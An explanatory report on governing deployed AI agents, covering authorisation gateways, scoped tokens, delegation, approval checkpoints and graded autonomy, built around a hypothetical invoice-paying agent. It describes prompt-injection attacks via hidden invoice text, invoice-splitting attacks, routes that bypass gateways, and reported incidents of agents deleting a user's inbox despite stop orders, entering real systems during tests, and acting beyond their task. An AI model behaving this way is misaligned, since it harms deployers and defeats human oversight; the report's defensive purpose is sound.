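# Governance mechanisms for deployed AI agents: authorisation boundaries, data access controls, accountability chains, circuit breakers and kill switches

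## Deployed AI agents and the controls placed on them

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. While a chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, an agent can send the email, update the customer's record and issue the promised refund. There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations using agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Most definitions include some independent planning and action over several steps. Governance of deployed agents covers the limits, records, duties and stopping mechanisms that an organisation applies to agents doing real work.

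A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent handles 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, averaging €600 each, so the company pays out €30,000 an hour. The agent can pay invoices of up to €2,000 without approval. Those between €2,000 and €20,000, about 40 a day, need a named person's approval, and larger ones go to the finance staff. The agent may never change a supplier's bank details.

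### The parts of an agent

The agent is built around a language model, which reads text and writes a continuation. The model cannot make payments on its own. The company gives it instructions in plain language (match each invoice to an order, ask when in doubt), a memory of earlier work, and tools. A tool is a connection to another system, such as the mailbox, the order database or the bank's payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and gives the details, and ordinary software carries it out.

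To process an €840 invoice for printer paper, the model might first call the mailbox tool to get the text of the invoice. It then finds an order for the same amount in the order database and checks the delivery log to confirm that the paper arrived before calling the payment tool. After each call, the software adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the same loop, in which an agent may fetch tools and data for its model many times during one task. If the delivery log shows that only half the order arrived, the model may email the supplier, pay half or ask a clerk, even though nobody programmed those options in advance.

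IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, a software agent that can read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault, but cannot change files, has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. If another agent could browse the web and rewrite files, but a person had to approve each step, it would have a much larger action-space and much less autonomy.

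The invoice agent's action-space includes payments of both €1,900 and €2,100, and only its autonomy differs between them. Changing bank details should be outside the action-space, but whether it is depends on the agent's tools. If the agent has a tool that can edit supplier records, it can still change the bank details even if its instructions tell it not to. The problem is greater with "computer use" agents, which operate a screen and keyboard as a person would and so can reach almost anything that a person at that computer could.

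Any one agent involves several parties. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three: the model developer, the system deployer, which builds and runs the system around the model, and the user, who sets the agent a goal. IMDA also lists the platform provider, the firm that builds the application and the tool providers, and it defines the deployer as the organisation that puts the agent to work, whoever built it. In the example, an AI laboratory developed the model, a software firm provides the platform, the company is the deployer, and the clerks in its accounts department are the users. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The company's suppliers hold none of them, although the agent reads what they write all day.

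### Why older controls fit badly

A conventional payment program follows steps that a programmer wrote, so testers can work through the branches and an administrator can grant exactly the permissions those steps need. An agent chooses its steps at run time. Booth and colleagues put to industry the open question of how to set "least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task requires, when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions will be required. IMDA also observes that existing login and permission systems are typically built for fixed permissions and a single individual, and that they cope poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights or passes part of its work to other agents.

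Staff also choose how to do their work, and companies manage them with training, supervision and the threat of dismissal. But a clerk knows that a letter from a supplier is not an order from the boss. A language model makes no such firm distinction, because the company's instructions and the material it reads both reach it as text. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in that material as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a PDF invoice stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has already approved payment to the new account.

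Developers train models to give their instructions priority, and they mark outside material as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. SQL injection is an older attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. Prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way, according to the agency, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. A deployer should therefore plan for an agent that will sometimes obey the wrong text, and also for ordinary mistakes, since an agent can call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong amount, without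 any attacker involved.

An agent's speed can also multiply its errors. The invoice agent finishes an invoice every 72 seconds, which is slow for software, but an error that goes unnoticed for an hour can still affect 50 payments. A clerk who checked every payment would redo much of the work and would become less attentive over time. IMDA warns that continuous approval leads to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well so far.

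### Rules inside the model and rules outside it

The company can put its €2,000 limit in the agent's instructions, which the model reads along with the rest of its input and usually follows. Or it can put the limit in a gateway, which is software outside the model that checks every tool call and allows, blocks or holds it. Suppose the model proposes a payment of €2,400. The gateway checks the invoice, the supplier and any approval against the company's own records, ignoring what the model has written about them. It finds no approval, so it holds the payment, alerts the named approver, logs the decision and tells the model that the payment is waiting.

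*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines this decision exactly. A call goes through only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check has run without error. For the invoice agent, the permission could cover payments of up to €20,000 to registered suppliers, the requirement would be a recorded approval above €2,000, and the prohibition would cover bank details. The condition about errors makes the gateway fail closed, meaning that it refuses actions it cannot judge, for instance because the approvals database is down.

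Sankar and colleagues also used a proof checker to prove that their software allows only calls that meet these conditions. The guarantee assumes that the records are accurate and that every consequential call goes through the gateway. An agent with another route to the bank, such as a browser already logged in to the bank's website, could bypass the gateway.

Enforcing a policy outside the model can prevent many more violations than giving the model the policy to follow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gave an open model with 26 billion parameters the written policy of a simulated airline and had it serve customers. Of the 353 calls that changed a booking or another record, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. Under a looser reading of the clause on customer confirmation, the share was 36.8%. Turning the same policy into rules enforced at a gateway outside the model reduced violations to 3 of 116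 calls (2.6%). In a simulated shop the improvement was smaller, from 30.8% to 6.9%.

That model was much smaller than the leading ones, and stronger models may well follow written rules more faithfully, though not perfectly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI flagship model, still attempted forbidden changes in the same airline simulation, and that fixed checks before each change raised its task success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers call this suggestive because they did not replicate it.

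A banking test by Yu and colleagues is closer to the case of the invoice agent. They planted an attacker's account number in material that the agent had to read, such as a bill. Without a gateway, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. A gateway that allowed payments only to parties the user had named or paid before blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 trials, however, the agent still acted on the planted instruction and sent money to somebody already in the payment history, which the rule allows. The gateway also blocked a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself. Success on ordinary tasks dropped from 79.2% to 70.8% with the gateway, although with only 16 tasks the drop could be chance.

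Once payments can go only to accounts on file, an attacker's best move is to change the file, so the invented company gives its agent no access to bank details. The drawback is that a person has to register every new supplier and every change of bank.

A stricter gateway can block much more legitimate work. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change. Delay is a minor drawback. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a check that also produces a signed record of each decision.

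Consistent with these results, IMDA advises deployers to prefer fixed, system-level safeguards to written instructions, especially for riskier actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second model may work better than a list of conditions.

### The questions the controls answer

A gateway can enforce only the rules it is given, so somebody must first decide what the agent may do. An authorisation boundary is the enforced limit between the actions an agent may take and those it may not. The invoice agent's boundary consists of its two thresholds and its ban on changing bank details.

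Data access controls separately govern what the agent may read and pass on. Without them, an agent could make every payment correctly and still email one supplier's prices to a competitor, using only a mailbox it needs for its work.

Someone must also be accountable for what the agent does. If it pays a forged €1,800 invoice without human approval, the company needs to know who set its spending limit, who was supposed to be monitoring it and what it had read beforehand. An accountability chain is the set of records and duties that connect the action to those people.

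A circuit breaker automatically halts some or all of an agent's actions when a defined trigger is met, and a kill switch lets an authorised person stop the agent immediately. These controls can limit an ongoing loss of €30,000 an hour, which good records alone cannot do.

Singapore's government divides the subject in much the same way. The minister Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November 2026 that confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

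### Where the set of controls came from

Most of these controls appeared together in the OpenAI white paper of December 2023, when agents could do little. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: checking that an agent suits its task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, setting cautious default behaviour, making its activity legible to users, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping it interruptible. They suggested that shutdowns might trigger automatically at a risk threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices. They did not cover the hijacking of agents by attackers in these practices, because they expected it to be a significant challenge needing practices of its own.

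By 2026 hijacking had become central to the discussion. In its draft, published that February, NIST asks how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage afterwards. On 1 May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and recommend starting with low-risk tasks.

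Singapore launched the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework groups its advice under four headings: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to act responsibly. IMDA presents the framework as a way for organisations to adopt agents with greater confidence. Version 1.5 adds guidance on choosing between written instructions and system-level controls, along with case studies from firms including the bank OCBC and the drug maker MSD. Most of the case studies are companies' accounts of their own systems, so they are better evidence of what firms do than of how well it works.

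None of these documents is a law. OpenAI's paper offers proposals, NIST is seeking comments on its draft, and the six agencies give advice. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. After an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national health database, Singapore's government told Parliament in October 2026 that its current guidelines and regulations already cover agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

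A week later the government released a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes the kit as checking the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. AsiaOne reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI firms that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through.

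## Authorisation boundaries: what an agent may do and for whom

The gateway in the invoice example compares each payment with a limit set for one particular agent. It receives only a network message, so it first has to establish who the sender is. In identification, the sender claims an identity, here by including the name "invoice agent" in the message. In authentication, the sender proves that claim, for example with a cryptographic signature that only the invoice agent's software can produce. In authorisation, the gateway decides what the authenticated sender may do.

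The difference between authentication and authorisation matters more for an agent than for conventional software, because an authenticated agent might still do anything its tools permit. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate security chiefs, therefore warns companies not to treat a valid credential or a connection to a tool as permission for everything the agent could do with it.

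### One payment, step by step

When the company starts the agent that handles the €840 invoice for printer paper, the agent needs an identity that other systems can check. One widely used framework for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). Software on the company's servers checks that the newly started program is the right one in the right place, then issues it a signed identity document. The document expires soon and renews automatically, so there is no permanent secret for a thief to copy.

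This works because the company controls the servers. A bank or a supplier cannot see into them, so it has no independent basis for trusting the document, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login and identity standards. South also thinks the document describes an agent in too little detail, because it identifies the program but not the model behind it or the model's version, which a bank might want to know before accepting a payment.

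The agent next needs an access token, a digital credential, usually short-lived, that defines what its holder may do. Most companies would issue it under OAuth 2.0, the standard used when a person lets one app see their calendar in another. An authorisation server checks who the agent is and whom it is working for, then issues a token with a scope, the list of things the token permits. The invoice agent's token might allow it only to create payments, only at the bank's payment service, for the next five minutes.

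OpenAI describes a two-stage version. Starting a task creates a task token tied to the running copy of the agent, the person who started the task and the task's purpose. The agent's software then exchanges the task token for narrower credentials, each good for one resource and one action. The invoice agent would first get a read-only credential for the order database, then a payment credential only if it reached the payment step.

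OpenAI advises companies to keep credentials out of the text the model reads. A model that has never seen a credential cannot paste it into an email, even if a malicious invoice contains instructions to do so. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a healthcare deployment that ran nine agents for 90 days on this principle, with a separate proxy program holding each agent's credentials. Automated security tests still found four high-severity problems.

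The payment call now reaches the gateway, whose job engineers usually split in two. A policy enforcement point intercepts the call, and a policy decision point, a separate service, holds the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". For the paper invoice, the enforcement point verifies the token and sends the decision point the details: the agent, the clerk it is working for, the supplier and the €840 amount. The decision point checks the company's records and returns "permit", and the enforcement point passes the payment to the bank. Because the rules are in one service, the security staff can lower the €2,000 limit without changing the agent. AuthZEN, a specification from an OpenID Foundation working group, standardises the messages between the two parts, so a company can combine one vendor's gateway with another vendor's policy service.

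A scope such as "create payments" allows a payment of €84,000 as well as one of €840. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, concern about such coarse, fixed scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests. With this extension of OAuth, the agent can request a token for one payment of €840 to one named supplier. If the bank also checks those details, a mistake in the gateway's rules no longer allows the agent to use the token for a larger payment.

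A short lifetime also limits the damage from a stolen token or a hijacked agent, though a fast agent can still do a lot of damage before the token expires. An agent that makes *v* payments a minute with a token lasting *T* minutes can make *v* × *T* payments. At its usual pace, the invoice agent can make 50 payments with an hour-long token, or €100,000 if each is at the €2,000 limit. A hijacked agent making one such payment a second could send €7.2 million in the same hour.

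A token that expires after a fixed number of uses avoids this problem. If it is good for one payment, the most that can be lost is €2,000, however fast the agent acts. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which limits on uses cut unauthorised operations 120-fold compared with limits on time. The ratio would vary with the agent's speed and the limits chosen, but the reasoning holds generally. South recommends counting uses because revocation (withdrawing a credential before it expires) can be slow to reach every system that accepts the credential.

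### Delegation and impersonation

Many deployers skip these mechanisms and give the agent an employee's password, which is the quickest way to get it working. NIST describes this practice as common among individuals and businesses. The agent then impersonates the employee, and other systems cannot tell the two apart.

Suppose a clerk lends the invoice agent her login. The agent can then do everything she can, including changing suppliers' bank details. The login doesn't distinguish the agent from the clerk, so the company's ban on the agent changing those details now depends on the model following its instructions. For the same reason, if the agent pays a forged €1,800 invoice, the bank's records will show that the clerk paid it.

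Long-lived API keys cause similar problems. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends to gain access to a service. It works for anyone who has it, it usually gives access to the whole service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs, as NIST observes. Ordinary access tokens also work for anyone who has them, which is why engineers call them bearer tokens. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key that its rightful holder keeps, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. South notes that the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services, such as bank transfers, requires tokens to be tied to their holder in this or a similar way.

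In delegation, a person or agent gives limited authority to another agent, which keeps its own identity. In OAuth, a delegated token can name both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. When an invoice agent acts for a clerk, the gateway can then apply the rules for both. The records keep the agent's payments separate from the clerk's own, and the company can cancel the agent's authority without locking her out.

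Some agents do not identify themselves separately from their users. A computer-use agent that clicks through the bank's website in the clerk's browser looks to the bank like the clerk, and South calls the two almost impossible to distinguish. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let agents sign their requests to websites, but the signature would show only which agent platform is visiting, not what the clerk has allowed the agent to do. NIST raises the same concern about agents that staff run on their own computers under their own accounts, and suggests confining them to a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine with limited access to anything else.

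An agent can also have its own identity without anyone being accountable for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools, had no authentication in its first design. It later allowed any client program to register itself automatically and receive credentials. South considers such open registration a critical flaw because it produces many clients with no link to a developer or organisation that could answer for them.

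### Where agent, user and task overlap

A delegated token names an agent and a clerk, who have different permissions. If only the agent's permissions counted, a junior clerk could have it make payments that she is not allowed to make herself. If only hers counted, the agent could do anything she can. The safe rule is that an action must be within the permissions of both, and within what the task needs:

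*effective permission = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the set of things that belong to all the sets. Suppose the clerk may pay office suppliers and edit their bank details, but may not pay building contractors. She has asked the agent to pay the €840 invoice.

| Proposed action | Agent may? | Clerk may? | Task needs it? | Result |
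|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €840 to the paper supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay €1,900 to the paper supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay €840 to a building contractor | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Change the paper supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | Refused |

The task column puts least privilege into practice. Without that column, the €1,900 payment would go through.

The intersection also helps against the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. Hidden text in a PDF invoice is one such attempt, since the agent has access to the company's bank account and the sender doesn't. Checking the user's permissions stops a junior clerk from exploiting the agent, but it does little about the PDF, because the clerk who started this task and the agent are both entitled to make payments. If the hidden instruction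 is to pay €1,900 to a registered supplier, only the narrow scope of the task can prevent the payment.

The task's permissions are the hardest of the three to write down. The company can list once what an agent or a clerk may do and revise the list occasionally, but tasks arrive all day in ordinary language. "Clear the stationery invoices before Friday" contains no amounts or payees. South suggests using an AI system to help translate such requests into formal rules. The clerk approves the plain-language instruction, but the system enforces the rules, so a wrong translation would become a boundary the clerk never approved.

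PAuth, a research system by Sharma and colleagues that Tallam describes, uses a task's description to derive the tool calls the task should involve, and ties the values in those calls to their expected sources. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs an "Intent Mandate" that captures the instruction, then approves a specific purchase by signing a "Cart Mandate". South explains that for work authorised in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate.

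Sometimes it isn't clear who the user is. The invoice agent often starts work when an email arrives, without a request from a clerk. The company then has to use standing permissions instead of a user's, perhaps those of the manager responsible for the agent, and these will be broader than one clerk's. An agent in a team's chat channel serves several people with different rights at once. Restricting it to what all of them may do can make it nearly useless if the channel includes a temporary worker, but letting it do what any of them may do gives that worker the finance director's powers. According to South, no widely used protocol supports such shared agents.

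### Agents that call other agents

The invoice agent could pass part of its work to another agent, such as one the warehouse runs to check deliveries. The warehouse agent needs to read the delivery record for one order but does not need to make payments. Each agent in a chain should therefore hold no more authority than the agent that called it, and preferably much less, which South calls scope attenuation. The system that the last agent calls must also be able to verify the chain back to the person who started it, because the last agent's identity alone does not show whose authority it is acting on.

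If an attacker takes over the warehouse agent, attenuation ensures that it cannot pay anybody. But narrowing an agent's permissions does not make its reports true, so the warehouse agent can still report that a missing delivery arrived in full, and the invoice agent may then pay based on that report.

There are two main ways to narrow a token. With OAuth's token exchange, the invoice agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for the warehouse agent. The server can apply current policy and can more easily cancel the tokens it has issued, but every step has to wait for it. Newer token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This suits fast-changing networks of agents, but there is not yet a reliable way to cancel these tokens once agents have passed them down a chain. A short wait for the server seems acceptable for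 an agent that spends 72 seconds on an invoice.

Transaction Tokens, another specification that NIST mentions, would carry the context of a request along a chain of people and agents. Each service could see who started the transaction and check that authority had narrowed along the way.

Permissions can also change while a chain is running. Suppose the clerk moves to another department at noon, an hour after starting a batch of 100 invoices. Tallam distinguishes three times when a system might check her authority: at the start, at each access, or before it delivers the result. Checking only at the start would let the agent keep paying invoices under permissions she no longer has. Checking before each payment avoids this but leaves the batch half finished. Checking at the end may be enough for a report, which the system can withhold, but would be too late for a payment.

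An agent's authority can also grow without an attacker. Tallam, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, describes two faults in a working business platform. In one, when the software failed to confine a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently continued with access to the whole system. In the other, the software failed to set the restriction but reported success, and users went on working without it. Competent engineers had built both parts and fixed them through ordinary maintenance. They fixed the first fault by making the software fail closed, so that a request without a valid workspace gets no answer. We cannot tell from two bugs on one platform how common the problem is, but a deployer could test for it by deliberately breaking the restriction and checking what the agent can still reach.

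### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has been trying to establish how far existing standards can meet these needs. In their February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues proposed a laboratory project that would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. Their candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. They limited the project to agents inside an organisation and left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference talk by a co-author of the draft, reports more than 600 formal responses.

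In the August post, which draws on those responses, NIST considers most of the problems old. It criticises five habits: sharing credentials, relying on long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and asking people for approval so often that they click "allow" without reading. It recommends building on existing standards and argues that short-lived, tightly scoped tokens restricted to one service are already possible. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to tokens in general.

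On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the sequel promised in the August post, on the principles behind durable designs. Such tenets guide the people who build identity systems, but they are not a standard that a product can pass or fail.

The February draft's questions are a good guide to what a deployer still has to work out alone. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and what information it must include. For example, if a software firm replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the bank might reasonably wonder whether it is still dealing with the same agent. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey what it intends, and whether its permissions should change automatically when it gains a new tool.

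Another question in the draft is how to set least privilege for an agent whose needs nobody can fully predict. OpenAI recommends starting with narrow permissions. When a legitimate task requires more, the agent pauses, and the company using it decides whether to grant a temporary extension. OpenAI also advises reviewing every meaningful change to a tool, because a connection that could only read data last month may be able to change it after an update. This approach avoids having to predict everything, but it causes more interruptions.

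Existing identity systems may not yet support such fine distinctions. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that agents and their users expect more detailed answers than the systems organisations have installed can provide.

### Permission rules under test

Yu and colleagues' payee rule protected the simulated bank well, but the less selective read-only rule that Sankar and colleagues tested blocked most legitimate work. Good rules therefore have to depend on the circumstances of each action.

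PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, takes more context into account by keeping a graph of which messages and tool results led to each call. A rule could, for example, forbid a payment to an account number that came from an email. Tallam reports that PCAS raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93% across several leading models. He also reports no policy violations under enforcement, so the two results presumably measure different things.

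Other systems have perfect test scores. In the tests that Tallam cites, PAuth completed every legitimate task and raised a warning on every injected attack. A design by Prakash, in which each token carries its own shrinking permissions, rejected all 600 attempted attacks and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token. If future attacks were drawn at random from the same population as those 600, the true failure rate would be below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply to real attackers, who study the defence and adapt to it.

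One evaluation tested the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier judges whether an action is allowed. On deliberately ambiguous cases, the classifier missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. It also never checked 36.8% of the actions that changed something, because the agent carried them out by editing files. A more accurate classifier would not have caught those, so a deployer first has to find every route to a consequential action.

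Rules that check each call separately can also miss a forbidden job split into steps that are harmless on their own. This attack, called semantic intent fragmentation, succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios, according to Tallam. Invoice splitting is a simple version familiar to accountants. The invoice agent needs approval to pay €6,000 but not €2,000, so a dishonest supplier could send three invoices for €2,000 each, and the gateway would allow all three. To catch them, the gateway would have to keep a record of earlier calls and add up payments by supplier or by order.

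### A refund within the limit

An agent can stay inside every limit and still do something the company would not want. Suppose a registered supplier emails to say it sent the company €1,500 by mistake and asks for a refund. The amount is below the €2,000 limit, and the supplier's account is on file. A gateway that checks only the amount and the payee would let the agent pay.

OpenAI discusses a similar case. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the price may both be within its limits, but renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of making contracts. An employee would probably recognise this and ask someone, and a conventional program would stop because it has no rule for renewals.

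The intersection rule handles both cases, as long as the company has described the task properly. If the agent's task is to pay invoices that match an order, a refund falls outside that task because it has no order, and a renewal does because it creates a new commitment. The gateway can refuse both or send them to a person.

But suppose the company adds refunds to the agent's work. Before allowing a refund, the gateway must find the original payment in the bank statement, and it finds the supplier's €1,500 there. The refund request is genuine. However, the purchasing manager told the supplier by phone yesterday that the company would keep the money until the supplier replaced some damaged chairs, and neither the agent nor the gateway has access to this information. The refund therefore passes every identity and permission check, even though the company does not want to pay it.

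More narrowly scoped tokens would not help here. The manager could enter the dispute in the supplier's record, where a rule could check for it, but this depends on people remembering to record their disputes. The company could instead require a person to approve every refund, but the agent would then save less time. The better choice probably depends on how many refunds there are. In either case, a permission sets the outer limit of what an agent may do, and some actions within that limit will be wrong in the circumstances.

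### A boundary that existed only in words

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Where the boundary was placed matters more here than how the models behaved. The models' input falsely stated that their surroundings were simulated. The network configuration should have kept the tests away from outside systems, but that limit was missing. Had the network blocked outside connections, what the models had been told or believed would have made no difference. With the network open, an accurate warning might have helped, but the outcome would still have depended on how each model responded to it.

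OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit and testing each control where it operates. For example, before a trial begins, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

The invoice company could make the same mistake during routine testing. Suppose it tries a new version of its agent on old invoices and tells the agent "this is a test, no money will move", but leaves a working payment token in the software. The agent would pay the old invoices a second time. A test token that the bank accepts only for simulated payments would prevent this, even if nobody told the agent about the test.

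## Human approval and graded autonomy

The purchasing manager in the refund example knew about a dispute that neither the agent nor the gateway could look up. The company can use such knowledge by having the gateway hold each refund until the manager approves or rejects it. This is an approval checkpoint, an authorisation boundary at which a person decides whether an action goes ahead.

The approval checkpoint belongs in the gateway, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to.

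### Actions, plans and watching

When a person approves each action, the gateway shows them one call, such as a payment of €2,400, and they allow or refuse it. Some systems also let the person correct the call, so an approver who knows about a €300 credit note could reduce the payment to €2,100 instead of refusing it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both simple approval and correction, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

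In plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, such as paying 30 named stationery invoices and emailing two suppliers about missing deliveries, and a person can delete or change steps before the work starts. The person makes one decision instead of 32, but this protects the company only if the gateway then refuses everything outside the plan. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of approval requests. The drawback is that the agent writes the plan before it has read everything, so it has to submit a new one if, for example, a delivery log later shows that half an order is missing.

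When a person monitors an agent, the agent acts without asking for approval, and the person can interrupt it. This suits a long job whose early steps are easy to undo. It doesn't suit payments, because the person may notice a bad one only after the money has gone.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement that mix these methods. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps while remaining free to take over, approve only critical steps, or just observe. The invoice agent is at the third level, since it needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

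### Where to put checkpoints

Two of IMDA's four grounds for requiring approval are high stakes and irreversibility. High-stakes actions include edits to sensitive data and actions that could make the company liable. Whether an action can be reversed may depend on who is on the other end. A company can usually get an overpayment back from a supplier but not from a fraudster, and it can't take back an email it has sent.

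Unusual behaviour is also a reason for an agent to ask for approval. It might ask about a €1,800 invoice from a supplier that normally bills €200, even though the amount is within its limit. Lastly, users can set their own limits. A clerk in a dispute with a supplier might ask to see all of that supplier's invoices until the dispute is settled.

Graded autonomy applies such criteria in advance, by sorting work into grades and giving the agent a different amount of freedom in each. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to receive all its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, the company scored each type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

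| Dayos tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
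| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the tier 1 tickets biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year on licences, but the case study doesn't include error rates. Access requests seem a doubtful fit for tier 1, because withdrawing access that the agent granted by mistake doesn't undo any disclosure that has already happened.

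*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The scheme grades the agent's tools instead of its tasks, and considers where the agent uses them.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production (live service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
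| Propose: draft a change or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act: change something directly | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive: delete something | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The agent can restart a program on a developer's test system without asking, but needs approval to restart it in the live service. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" tool alongside every "act" tool, so that most changes pass through ordinary review. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements.

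Grading by tool helps when a task turns out to be more serious than it looked. A Dayos ticket that starts as a routine access request might end up needing a change to security settings. A gateway that grades each call would hold that change for approval regardless of the ticket's classification.

### What an approval covers

Suppose the approver allows a payment of €6,000 to a furniture supplier. If the gateway records only "furniture payment approved", a hijacked agent could send €16,000 instead. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway suspends the call and shows the approver its exact details, who asked for it and why, and a preview of its effect. The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool and the call's details, a short string that in practice changes if the data changes. It computes the hash again before releasing the payment, so an altered amount or account number triggers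 a new request for approval.

A hash alone doesn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, because the second call is identical to the first. The gateway must also mark the approval as used. The approval should also expire, since circumstances change. For example, the supplier may issue a credit note between approval on Monday and payment on Thursday.

Some products let approvals last much longer. IMDA reports that in Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The system can still ask again if a later command looks suspicious, for example if the agent has added a second instruction to the end of an approved one.

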